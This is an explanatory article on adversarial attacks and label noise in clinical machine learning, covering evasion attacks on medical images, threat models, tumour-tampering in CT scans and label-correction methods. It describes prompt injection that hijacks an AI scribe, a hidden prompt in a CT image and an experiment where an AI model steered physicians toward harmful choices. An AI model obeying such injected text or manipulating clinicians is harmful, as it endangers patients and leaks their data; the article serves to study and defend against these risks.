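# Adversarial robustness and noisy-data methods from cybersecurity in clinical machine learning

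## How methods against attackers and bad data came into medicine

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on programs that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. It developed in computer security, where people are always trying to get past spam filters and virus detectors. Security researchers also developed methods for handling mistakes in training data, whether accidental or planted. Since about 2018, other researchers have been applying both sets of methods to medicine, where learned models analyse scans, heart traces and patient records. Not all of these methods suit medicine well. A hospital has few people trying to fool its models but many honest errors, and a method designed to stop attacks may do little about those errors.

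### How a clinical model is built and scored

A clinical model starts as a general formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. Developers collect past cases, each pairing an input with a label, the answer somebody recorded. In training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the formula's outputs mostly match the labels. The developers then test the model on patients they kept out of training, because a model can score well on familiar cases by memorising them. Hospitals wait until after testing to run the model on new patients, whose answers nobody knows yet.

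Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built a model that classifies photographs of the retina by whether diabetes has damaged it enough to need a referral. They took public photographs already graded for severity, converted the grades to yes or no, set aside about 12% of the photographs for testing, and fine-tuned a network already trained on everyday pictures. Other clinical models follow the same steps with different inputs. *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Qayyum, Qadir and colleagues, 2020) describes models that predict cardiac arrest from heart signals, models that predict death or length of stay from health records, and language software that annotates radiologists' reports.

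Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom such a model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and 900 do not, and the model flags 90 from each group. Sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, but half the alarms are false. Both figures also depend on the threshold at which the model raises an alarm. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random diseased patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means that every diseased patient scores below every healthy one, which rarely happens unless someone has deliberately caused it.

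Attackers usually choose how to change an input by using the gradient, a list of slopes that show how fast the model's error rises as each number in a calculation increases. Training uses the slopes for the parameters to reduce the error. An attacker leaves the parameters alone, uses the same software to compute the slopes for the input (each pixel, say), and changes the input to increase the error.

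An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient directly. An attacker with black-box access lacks them and must either query the model and observe its outputs, or build a substitute model and attack that, hoping the attack also works on the original. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also includes intermediate cases, such as an attacker who knows a model's design but not its parameters.

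### From spam filters to chest X-rays

By January 2004 the standard spam filter was Bayesian. It judged a message by how often its words had appeared in earlier spam and earlier legitimate mail. These filters were so accurate that *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy* (Yerazunis, 2004), a paper for that month's MIT Spam Conference, was mainly about how to gain the last tenth of a percent of accuracy.

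At the same conference John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the filter POPFile, explained how to beat a spam filter. According to Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each with random words added. Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter, which gradually identified the words that worked. Random words alone got only about 0.04% of messages delivered. The attack depended on knowing which messages got through, so blocking the hidden images that reported a delivery back to the sender was enough to stop it.

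Later in 2004, one academic group showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording could get spam past simple filters and leave the message readable, and a second group showed the same in 2005. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) count these as the field's first real papers and object to later authors dating its beginning to 2014. Spammers, working without this theory, began putting their text inside images in 2005. Filter makers responded with software that reads text in images, so spammers added noise to the images.

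Attacks on training data came next, against detectors of computer worms in 2006 and against spam filters in 2008. Mason (2008) passed on the abstract of the spam study in *interesting paper*, a post to the mailing list of the SpamBayes filter. According to the abstract, an attacker who supplied 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless. The attacker would load spam with a huge dictionary of ordinary words, so that a filter trained on it would start blocking ordinary mail. Mason added that he hadn't seen spammers doing this.

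Malware researchers also had a labeling problem, which may be the more useful one for medicine. They needed labels for far more files than anyone could analyze by hand, so they used the verdicts of antivirus products. Many relied on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many of these products. In *Measuring and modeling the label dynamics of online anti-malware engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal and noted that the products often disagree. A label can also take almost a year to settle, according to *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation* (2021).

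Taking a majority vote among antivirus products helps less than it should. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) points out that many products give correlated answers and that some appear to change their verdicts after seeing the others'. The same difficulty arises when a second radiologist reads a scan with the first one's report open.

Noisy labels remain a problem in security too. *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance* (2026) still finds that general-purpose methods for handling them struggle on malware, which has many complicated features. Some malware detectors do better, such as *CITADEL* (2025), which kept an F1 score (a combined measure of missed malware and false alarms) above 88% with a fifth of its training labels wrong. But those labels were flipped at random, and the errors of antivirus products that copy one another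 are not random.

The work that eventually reached hospitals began in 2013, when a security group and an image-recognition group independently used the gradient to construct attacks. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, the security group of Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) got malicious PDF files past several kinds of detector. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the image-recognition group of Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made a network misclassify photographs by changing them so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Many of these images also fooled other networks, including networks trained on different pictures, which is why an attack can work without knowing the target's parameters.

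Adversarial attacks reached medicine in 2018, when Finlayson and colleagues tested them on three image models they had trained: the retina model, one that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and one that finds melanoma in skin photographs. On unaltered images, the models had AUROCs of 0.910, 0.937 and 0.858, respectively. White-box attacks that a person could not see reduced all three to 0.000, and black-box attacks reduced them to 0.002, 0.014 and 0.071.

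The term "black-box" understates what the attacker knew, since the substitute model had the same design as its target. Biggio and Roli would call this a grey-box attack. Finlayson and colleagues reasonably reply that most successful medical image models of the time started from one of a few public networks, so an attacker could probably guess the design.

More studies soon followed. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) identified only two earlier studies of attacks on medical images, the Finlayson paper and one by Paschali and colleagues. In *Security and Privacy in Machine Learning for Health Systems*, de Aguiar, Traina and Traina (2023) narrowed 1,330 search results to 40 papers, 17 on attacks, 14 on defences and 9 on privacy. X-rays were a common subject. Because the search terms required a mention of medical images, the review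 is poor evidence of how much work exists on heart signals or health records.

### Four kinds of bad data

"Robustness" in this literature can refer to any of four problems. People confuse them because they all lead to a wrong answer, but they need different remedies.

Random input noise is accidental damage to the input. An MRI scan takes minutes, for example, and a patient who shifts or breathes during it can cause streaks in the image. Label noise means errors in the recorded answers, though the input may be flawless. Distribution shift is a difference between the patients or machines in the training data and those the model is later used on. Qayyum and colleagues cite a study in which a model trained on older records was worse at predicting death and length of stay when it was applied to later ones. Deliberate manipulation means that someone has intentionally changed either the input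 at the time of use (an evasion attack) or the training data beforehand (a poisoning attack). Only deliberate manipulation belongs to adversarial machine learning proper, and Vassilev and colleagues expressly exclude accidental flaws from their taxonomy.

Noise and manipulation are kept apart for a mathematical reason. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains it with a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the model has n inputs and weights of average size m, and an attacker can change each input by at most ε. If the attacker raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one, all the changes push the total in the same direction, and it moves by ε × m × n. Random changes of the same size push in both directions and mostly cancel, so the total typically moves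 by only ε × m × √n if the weights are about equal in size.

A colour image 224 pixels square has n = 150,528 values. If each weight has size 0.01 and each value moves by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, random noise shifts the model's total by about 0.04. Changes of the same size, chosen to push the total in one direction, shift it by about 15.

Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they behave enough like one for the argument to hold. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits, with a standard deviation of 1 on the same 0-to-1 scale, which left the digits barely readable to people. The network still classified 51% of them correctly, but changes chosen to mislead it, about a sixteenth as large, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

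Training on random noise does little to protect a model against changes chosen by an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a network that misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits. Training it with random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial changes left the error at 86.2% in one version and 90.4% in another, whereas training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%. So a hospital that tests a model on grainy images learns very little about how the model would handle an attack.

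Averaging also removes errors in labels when they are independent of one another, but much of the error in medical records isn't. Suppose 90% of patients with a certain X-ray pattern have a disease. If clerks flip 20% of the labels at random, the records will show disease in 74% of those patients. That is still a clear majority, so with enough cases the model learns the right answer. If the clerks make no mistakes but the radiologists share a habit that makes them miss the disease 60% of the time, the records will show it in only 36%. The model then learns that the pattern is harmless, and more data from the same radiologists will only reinforce this mistake. An attacker who can choose which labels to change does even more damage, by placing the errors where they affect the model most.

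Distribution shift falls somewhere between random error and deliberate attack. A new scanner alters every image in much the same way, so the effects don't average out across images, but nobody chose the alteration to harm the model. The distinction between shift and attack is less clear in security, because malware changes over time partly to escape detectors. Hospital data drift for other reasons, such as new equipment or new ways of coding a diagnosis.

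### What is different in a hospital

Security researchers usually had plenty of files but few good labels. Among the malware collections that *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation* compares, the only one with fully trustworthy labels holds 1,260 files. Researchers could still gather more files and get more opinions on how to label them by running more antivirus products. Medicine has no equally easy way to get more opinions, and Qayyum and colleagues describe enough labelled data as hard to get. Methods that discard suspicious cases, or that need many examples to average out errors, are therefore less practical in medicine.

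Medical labels are also harder to verify than malware labels. An expert can nearly always determine what a program does by taking it apart, and malware researchers treat the remaining error as negligible. Specialist radiologists, however, disagree with each other on well-defined tasks, and for many scans no further examination would settle the disagreement. There may therefore be no correct label for a label-correction method to restore.

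Medicine's best protection against attacks seems to be the clinician who reviews the model's output. A clinician should catch a healthy scan that the model labels as cancer. Review is much weaker on borderline cases, which Finlayson and colleagues expect a sensible attacker to pick. Not every tool includes this review, either. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration permitted the sale of a tool for diabetic eye disease that gives its result without a clinician's reading. Cybersecurity also uses human reviewers. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that passes its uncertain cases to analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, made mostly by cropping, masking or blurring rather than by gradient-based methods.

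Of the differences between security and medicine, rare patients are the one most likely to lead to accidental harm. Many security methods treat unusual items as suspect, which is reasonable for network traffic, but in a clinic the unusual item may be a child with a rare disease. Even for malware, the 2020 survey of Windows malware warns that discarding files that are hard to label leaves a model without examples near the border between harmless and malicious. Many patients fall near the equivalent border in medicine, and they are often the ones who would benefit most from a second opinion.

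Attackers have more freedom to alter medical images than malware or spam. Altered malware must still run and altered spam must still sell something, whereas an altered X-ray only has to look like an X-ray. Medical images are also highly standardised in position and exposure, so an attack doesn't have to survive the odd angles and bad light that spoil attacks on a self-driving car's camera, for example. Neither difference shows that anyone has a motive to attack medical images.

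Security methods also tend to assume that the defender can keep retraining the model. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026), for instance, presents a malware detector that keeps learning as malware changes, and tests it with as little as 5% of the data labelled. A hospital model is harder to update because it sits inside large proprietary software, and changing it may need a regulator's approval as well as engineering work. Finlayson and colleagues expect weaknesses in medical software to last for years after discovery, and they cite as a precedent the codes that hospitals use to record diagnoses. As late as 2013 most American hospitals still used the 1978 edition, although its replacement had come out in 1990, and estimates for switching ran to $20 million and 15 years at a large centre.

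## Deciding which attacks on a clinical system are plausible

No hospital can defend a machine learning model against everything, so security teams begin by writing a threat model, which states the attacks they expect. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) describe the usual threat model, which covers an attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. They object that it considers only the machine learning model, when an attacker has to get past the whole system around it. A clinical threat model also needs to cover what the attack would damage and what would then happen to the patient.

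### Writing a threat model for a chest X-ray tool

A clinical threat model has six entries. The asset is whatever the attack would damage, such as a diagnosis or an insurer's money. The attacker should be a particular kind of person, such as a billing clerk or an extortionist, because "a hacker" is too vague to reason about. The goal is what that person gains from the attack. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the model, which can range from nothing to every parameter. Access covers what the attacker can change and observe, since someone who never sees the model's output can't tell whether an attack worked. Harm is what happens to the patient if nobody notices the attack.

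The remaining question is whether the same person could reach the same goal with less effort or expense. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) point out that people attack only when the benefit outweighs the effort and expense. They also surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared the answers with what research papers assume. All six kinds of attack they studied were possible against some real systems, but the papers tended to assume that attackers could do too much, such as control a large share of the training data or make an unrealistic number of queries.

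When a model checks chest X-rays for lung cancer, the X-ray machine's workstation first sends each image to the picture archive, a central server that many departments can reach. The model takes a copy from the archive, and its result appears beside the image on the radiologist's screen. The radiologist writes a report, and the referring doctor acts on it. The billing department then turns the visit into codes for the insurer, which may run its own software on the claim.

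Suppose first that an intruder wants a particular patient's cancer to go untreated, which makes the diagnosis the asset at risk. The intruder needs write access to the image archive and, to fool the model with an invisible change, either the model's parameters or a substitute model that closely approximates it. The patient could die, but only if the radiologist also misses the tumour, which is still visible in the image. An intruder with that much access might find it more effective to change the radiology report instead.

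Suppose a clinic wants payment for a procedure the patient doesn't need. The assets at risk are the insurer's money and the accuracy of the patient's record. The clinic knows little about the insurer's software beyond which past claims it approved. But the clinic has full, legitimate control of the image until it submits the claim, so it doesn't have to break into any system. The patient ends up with a false diagnosis on file and perhaps an unnecessary operation.

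### The motive in medical billing

In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, March 2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued that clinics like this one are the most likely attackers. They knew of no sophisticated attacks in health care, but argued that ordinary participants already had the motive. American insurers process billions of claims a year and increasingly use machine learning to catch the fraudulent ones, while doctors and hospitals want their claims paid. They put medical fraud at $250 billion.

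Their main comparison is with upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive service than the one the patient received, and which they call rampant. Other practices fall short of fraud. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors on its website not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject the combination. It advised them to bill instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is true, but the doctor has chosen the input to change an algorithm's output. Software could search for combinations like this much faster than a billing clerk.

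Finlayson and colleagues expect fraud to become more sophisticated as insurers ask for more evidence. Suppose an insurer runs a melanoma classifier on a photograph of a mole before paying for its removal. A dishonest clinic might first send a picture of someone else's mole. If the insurer starts checking whose mole it is, the clinic could make an invisible change to the right picture or photograph the mole from a different angle. The article proposes storing a digital fingerprint of each image when it is taken. The fingerprint would expose later edits, but not a misleading camera angle or choice of billing codes.

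Upcoding is good evidence of a motive, but it doesn't show that anyone needs adversarial methods, since it is already profitable without them. *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* (Slee, 2019) also objects to casting doctors as the attackers. A doctor who rewords a record to overturn a wrongful refusal is technically doing the same thing as one who cheats, and when the right diagnosis is uncertain, nobody can tell the two apart from the input. Slee adds that the article being criticized mostly neglects insurers, who gain from refusing valid claims. A threat model for claims review should therefore include the insurer as a possible attacker.

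### The case for doubt

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris respond to Finlayson and colleagues by arguing that altering a scan without detection takes considerably more effort than altering the medical record to the same effect. They rate white-box evasion as impractical against a typical organisation, but evasion by less knowledgeable attackers as realistic. They base these ratings on judgement rather than measurement.

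Hardening a model against attacks usually lowers its accuracy, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A on unattacked inputs, the hardened one has accuracy A − z, and a fraction p of all inputs are attacks. Assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, that the hardened model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on others, and that all errors are equally harmful. The two models are then equally accurate overall when z = A × p. If A is 95% and 1% of inputs are attacks, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 of a percentage point.

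An insurer might conceivably face attacks on 1% of its inputs, but a hospital's own X-ray tool almost certainly doesn't. With one attack per 100,000 images, hardening is worthwhile only if it causes less than one extra error per 100,000 patients. The limit returns to about 0.94 of a percentage point only if an error caused by an attacker does a thousand times as much harm as an ordinary one, which seems implausible for a missed cancer.

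Real attackers also seem to prefer simple methods. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which held over 1,600 reports in August 2022, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In their phishing study, attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred their web pages, though the researchers concede that they can't prove nobody used a gradient. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) likewise reports that there is still no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients against software that detects network intrusions.

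Clinicians have more information than the model does. A radiologist looks at the image itself, may have earlier scans to compare it with, and usually knows why the patient came in.

### Replies to the doubters

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) raises the possibility that an attacker without access to a model's gradients could still make random changes and keep whichever works best. But this takes many attempts. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reviews documented evasion cases outside medicine and finds that attackers typically start by getting unlimited queries to the model. An intruder in a hospital archive has no obvious way to do that, but a clinic can experiment slowly because it gets an approval or a refusal for every claim it files.

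Editing the record is easier than altering an image, but it doesn't help every attacker. A clinic can already write what it likes in its own records, and an insurer would ask for the image precisely because it doesn't trust those records. If software alone decides the claim, no radiologist will look at the image. This is the strongest argument that attacks on claims review are plausible, but it depends on how many insurers work this way. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that many insurers were beginning to require images and text, and their melanoma classifier was only an example of what might follow.

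Altering scans also has advantages of timing and scale over forging reports. A forged report contradicts the scan it describes, and the radiologist who wrote the original may notice. If malware alters the scan before the radiologist reads it, the radiologist's honest report will match the altered scan. The malware can also alter every scan that passes through. In AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, Renato Cuocolo of the University of Salerno describes a future extortionist who mixes a small share of corrupt data into a hospital's systems, then offers to sell the hospital a list of the data it can trust.

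Clinicians may be a weaker safeguard against attacks than sceptics assume. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 225 physicians made decisions about anonymised neurocritical care cases with the help of an AI model. The physicians did not know that the model had been instructed to steer them towards the right options in one condition and towards harmful ones in the other. Harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%, and experience gave no clear protection. Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation. However, this attack requires control of the model's instructions, which is a lot of access, and a model that gives arguments for its recommendations is probably more persuasive than a score beside an X-ray.

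### Scans that deceive the radiologist too

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) removed the radiologist's advantage by changing what the scan shows. They trained one network to add lung tumours to CT scans and another to remove them. The software cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks its centre, fills the gap with tissue that matches the surroundings, adds noise like the scanner's, and pastes the cube back. It needs no human help, so malware could run it inside a hospital network.

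They then asked three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, to diagnose 80 scans without telling them about the tampering. Tumours had been added to 30 scans and removed from another 30, and the remaining 20 were untouched. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the scans with added tumours, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of the scans with tumours removed. They made one error in 60 readings of the untouched scans. The tampering also deceived a prize-winning cancer detection model in all 30 scans with added tumours and 26 of the 30 with tumours removed. The paper's text gives higher success rates for removal than these counts support.

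Warning the radiologists helped only partly. In a second trial of 20 scans, removals still succeeded about nine times in ten, and additions succeeded 60% or 70% of the time (the paper gives both figures). Crude forgery was much easier to catch. When the team pasted real tumours into ten healthy scans, one radiologist identified all ten but also called three genuine scans fake.

With a hospital's permission, the team tested whether an attacker could reach its scans. They waited one night for cleaners to open the doors, then hid a small computer between the CT scanner and the archive. Installing it took 30 seconds. They intercepted the scan of a medical dummy, which crossed the network unencrypted, and within ten minutes had collected the passwords of more than 27 staff.

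The diagnostic trials were small and covered only lung nodules, and in the hospital the team intercepted only the dummy's scan. Even so, this is a more serious threat than an invisible change to the pixels. The altered scan does show a tumour, or shows none, so even a perfect model would give the wrong diagnosis. Hardening the model therefore doesn't help, and the hospital has to protect the image from tampering.

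### What has actually happened

Raff and colleagues count an attack as real only if it happened outside academia and somebody intended harm. By that standard, the public record appears to contain no confirmed attack on a deployed clinical model. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026) alleges an attack, still unconfirmed, in which invisible changes affected 340 to 400 chest X-rays at an NHS trust in the east of England. The article names neither the trust nor the vendor.

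The closest example to a real attack is a flaw that security researchers found in a product already in use. According to *The Silent Global Breach* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, one of its researchers noticed a doctor using an AI scribe, which writes up consultations, during an appointment in fall 2025. Within two hours, HiddenLayer's team found that hidden text in an imported medical record could take over the scribe's model. The model could then exploit a flawed PDF service to obtain passwords and two weeks of consultation transcripts. The scribe handled over two million patient visits a week. HiddenLayer, which sells protection against such attacks, doesn't name the product and reports no malicious use.

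Most other examples are experiments or scenarios. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) reports that prompt injection succeeded in 94.4% of 216 test conversations with virtual patients. *No Evidence of Disease* (2026) investigates how an attacker could make models write dangerous reports on chest CT scans. Karolinska Institutet (2026) outlines what it calls a hypothetical attack, in which people book ordinary appointments and give scripted histories to corrupt the data that AI scribes produce.

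Ordinary breaches do obvious damage. Behrends, reporting from the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, describes a phishing email that forced a county's health service to use pen and paper for months. The same article describes a prompt hidden in an abdominal CT image that instructed the model to ignore the pathology. Counting both as "AI security incidents" would make attacks on models look much better documented than they are.

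The lack of confirmed cases is stronger evidence against attacks that are easy to notice. A hospital would almost certainly notice ransomware, but it might never discover a well-made false tumour. In the blind trial by Mirsky and colleagues, only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, a patch of noise in one scan.

The ranking below weighs the three criteria together, so an attack that needs little access and has some record of real use ranks above a more harmful one that has been shown only in the laboratory.

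| Rank | Attack | Access needed | Likely harm | Evidence of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing or ransomware against the hospital | Low: one employee's mistake | High: care slows or stops for many patients | Documented; the model is not the target (Behrends) |
| 2 | Choosing billing codes to get past claims software | Low: ordinary billing work | Mostly financial, plus misleading records | Common practice, without adversarial algorithms (Finlayson and colleagues) |
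| 3 | Hidden instructions in a record that an AI scribe reads | Low: a document in the patient's file | High: stolen data, possibly false notes | Researchers found the flaw in a deployed product; no known malicious use (HiddenLayer) |
| 4 | Prompt injection against a medical chatbot | Low to moderate: text the chatbot reads, or its interface | High: dangerous advice | Laboratory only (Korea JoongAng Daily) |
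| 5 | Altering an image before sending it to an insurer's model | Low: the clinic's own images | Moderate: wrongful payment, false diagnosis | Hypothetical (Finlayson and colleagues) |
| 6 | Adding or removing tumours in scans | High: the archive or its network | Very high: the radiologist is deceived too | Reader trials and an authorised break-in (Mirsky and colleagues) |
| 7 | Corrupting training data through staged appointments | Moderate: many coordinated patients | High: errors across many patients | Hypothetical (Karolinska Institutet) |
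| 8 | Invisible changes aimed at a hospital's own image model | Very high: the archive, plus the model or a close copy | Moderate where a radiologist reads every scan | Laboratory only, apart from one unconfirmed report (AI Security Wire) |

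## Finding and correcting wrong labels

A clinical model trained on wrong labels learns the labellers' mistakes, and errors in the test labels obscure how well it performs. Malware researchers faced the same problem, but most of the methods now tried in medicine came from research on everyday photographs.

### Where the errors come from

Few hospitals can pay radiologists to label 100,000 X-rays, so developers often use software to extract diagnoses from old radiology reports. The US National Institutes of Health released 112,000 chest X-rays labelled this way. Radiologists later reread about 30,000 of them for a competition, looking for the cloudy patches that suggest pneumonia. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, compared the two sets of labels for 26,684 images. The software had labelled 808 of these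 images as pneumonia, but the radiologists saw pneumonia-like patches in only 367 of those. They also saw such patches in 556 of the 6,669 images that the software had labelled as having no finding.

Some of the mismatch comes from ambiguous terms. The software labelled another 12,539 images as "consolidation" or "infiltration", which may or may not mean pneumonia, and the radiologists saw a pneumonia-like patch in about a third of these. The people who wrote the original reports may also have known about symptoms that don't show on an X-ray.

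Developers often label patient records with a rule, such as counting anyone with a certain billing code as having the disease. But a billing code records what a hospital asked an insurer to pay for. If a doctor follows the Endocrine Society's advice and bills for high blood pressure rather than metabolic syndrome, a model trained on that record learns that the patient doesn't have the syndrome. Tjandra and Wiens (2023), in *Leveraging an Alignment Set in Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, point out that labelling rules tend to be less reliable for rarer conditions, such as drug-induced liver injury, and that somebody has to check the rules against patients' full charts.

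Experts also disagree with each other, and even with themselves. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* attributes some of a single reader's inconsistency to fatigue. Experts may also disagree about which labels are wrong. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) asked three dermatologists whether the diagnoses attached to 400 skin photographs were clearly wrong. Their agreement was about 0.42, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

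Other labels are wrong because developers collected them too early. A patient whose cancer is diagnosed next year counts as healthy in this year's data, as does one who moves away and is diagnosed elsewhere. Laboratory test errors also produce wrong labels. In *Addressing label noise for electronic health records*, Yang, Triendl and colleagues (2024) used PCR results as labels for COVID-19 and cited estimates that the test detected 80% to 90% of infections. At that rate, 10% to 20% of infected patients would have had the wrong label.

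*Maat* (2020) attributes the disagreement among antivirus products to the lack of a universal standard for naming malware. *Beyond Labeling* (2019) compared the family names from one set of detection rules with those from antivirus products for 1,196 malicious files. Only three names appeared in both, and each family named by the rules had an average of 4.2 different antivirus names.

Vote counting labels an app malicious once enough antivirus products flag it. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) studies a refinement that recalculates this threshold as the products change. Collecting extra opinions on a label is more expensive for a hospital.

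### Three types of label noise

Label noise is random if every case has the same chance of getting a wrong label. It is class-dependent if the chance depends only on the true diagnosis, and case-dependent if it also depends on the particular patient or image. (Computer scientists call the last type instance-dependent.)

A transition matrix, T, describes class-dependent noise. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that a case truly in class i has the label j, so every row adds up to 100%. Suppose that labels miss 20% of ill patients and wrongly mark 5% of healthy patients as ill:

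| | Labelled healthy | Labelled ill |
|---|---|---|
| Truly healthy | 95% | 5% |
| Truly ill | 20% | 80% |

If 10% of patients are ill, a group of 1,000 has 100 ill patients and 900 healthy ones. Suppose 80 of the ill patients are labelled correctly, and 45 of the healthy ones are wrongly labelled ill. Then 125 patients (12.5%) are labelled ill, and 45 of those labels (36%) are wrong. This share is high because healthy patients outnumber ill ones nine to one, so mislabelling even 5% of them adds many false labels.

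No single matrix can describe case-dependent noise. Suppose half of the ill patients are women, and the labels miss 30% of the ill women but only 10% of the ill men. The matrix shows only the average, 20%, but the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn. Tjandra and Wiens give the example of heart disease, which doctors are more likely to miss in women. Similarly, people are more likely to mislabel atypical growths in the bowel, according to *Typicality- and instance-dependent label noise-combating*.

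### A perfect model with 64% sensitivity

Wrong test labels can make a good model look bad. In the example above, a perfect model would flag exactly the 100 patients who are ill. But 125 patients are labelled ill, and the model would flag only 80 of them, so its measured sensitivity would be 64%. Its measured specificity would be 97.7%, because it would also flag the 20 ill patients among the 875 labelled healthy. A worse model that had learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes could easily score higher.

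Bernhardt and colleagues showed that this can lead developers to choose the wrong model. They used everyday photographs and simulated errors in 40% of the labels. With case-dependent errors, two models scored 69.9% and 65.8% against the true labels but 45.9% and 46.5% against the noisy labels, so the worse model appeared better. With random errors, the noisy scores were also far too low, but two models were still ranked correctly. Correcting the labels of a tenth of the test images restored the correct ranking in the case-dependent comparison, though the scores differed by less than 0.1 of a percentage point. Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the test labels to an acceptable level before working on the training labels.

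Using a model to decide which test labels to correct creates another bias, because the corrected test set can favour similar models. For this reason, *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (2023) estimated how many labels in its skin datasets were wrong but did not correct them. When a model's measured error rate falls to about that estimate, further reductions may only mean that the model is learning to match the wrong labels.

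### Learning from wrong labels without finding them

Training reduces the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the recorded label a low probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Loss correction keeps every label but changes the loss computed from it. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) describe two versions in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*.

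Forward correction converts the model's prediction about the patient into a prediction about the recorded label. If the model gives a patient a 60% chance of being ill, the matrix above implies that the chance of an "ill" label is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 50%. Training then compares the 50% with the recorded label. If the model gives a patient a 100% chance of being ill, the predicted chance of a "healthy" label is still 20%.

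Backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of the matrix. For a patient labelled ill, the corrected loss is 1.27 times the loss for "ill" minus 0.27 times the loss for "healthy". For a patient labelled healthy, it is 1.07 times the loss for "healthy" minus 0.07 times the loss for "ill". Among truly ill patients, 80% get the first formula and 20% the second, so their average corrected loss equals the loss that correct labels would have given.

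Patrini and colleagues proved that either version leads to the same best model as clean labels would. The forward version worked better in their experiments. But the proofs assume that the noise is class-dependent and that developers know the matrix, which they rarely do. Patrini and colleagues estimate it from "perfect examples", cases that certainly belong to one class. If a model trained on the noisy labels gives an unmistakably ill patient an 80% chance of an "ill" label, they enter 80% in the matrix as the chance that any ill patient is labeled "ill". In medicine this probably underestimates labeling errors, because doctors seldom mislabel unmistakable cases.

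### Finding the wrong labels

Confident learning tries to identify individual wrong labels. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) split the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others, so that a model can't simply reproduce a label it memorised in training. They then set a threshold for each class, equal to the average predicted probability of that class among the cases labelled with it. For each case, they find the classes whose predicted probability reaches the threshold and pick the most probable one. If that class differs from the case's label, the label is a likely error.

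Suppose the average predicted probability of illness is 0.6 for patients labelled ill, and the average predicted probability of health is 0.9 for patients labelled healthy. These averages are the thresholds. If a patient labelled healthy has a 0.7 probability of illness and a 0.3 probability of health, only the "ill" threshold is met, so the label is probably wrong. If both probabilities are 0.5, neither threshold is met and the case is left undecided. The counts of likely errors also give an estimate of how often each class is mislabelled as each other class. The developers remove the suspicious cases and train a new model on the rest, giving extra weight to classes that lost many cases. The method assumes class-dependent noise and reasonably good predictions. Its separate thresholds are meant to protect rare classes, for which models tend to give lower probabilities.

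*Co-teaching* (2018) trains two networks at once and removes suspicious cases during training. In each small batch, each network picks the cases on which its loss is lowest, and the other network learns from those. The method relies on networks usually learning simple, consistent patterns before they memorise odd cases, so a high loss early in training suggests a wrong label. Using two networks gives each a chance to correct the other's mistakes.

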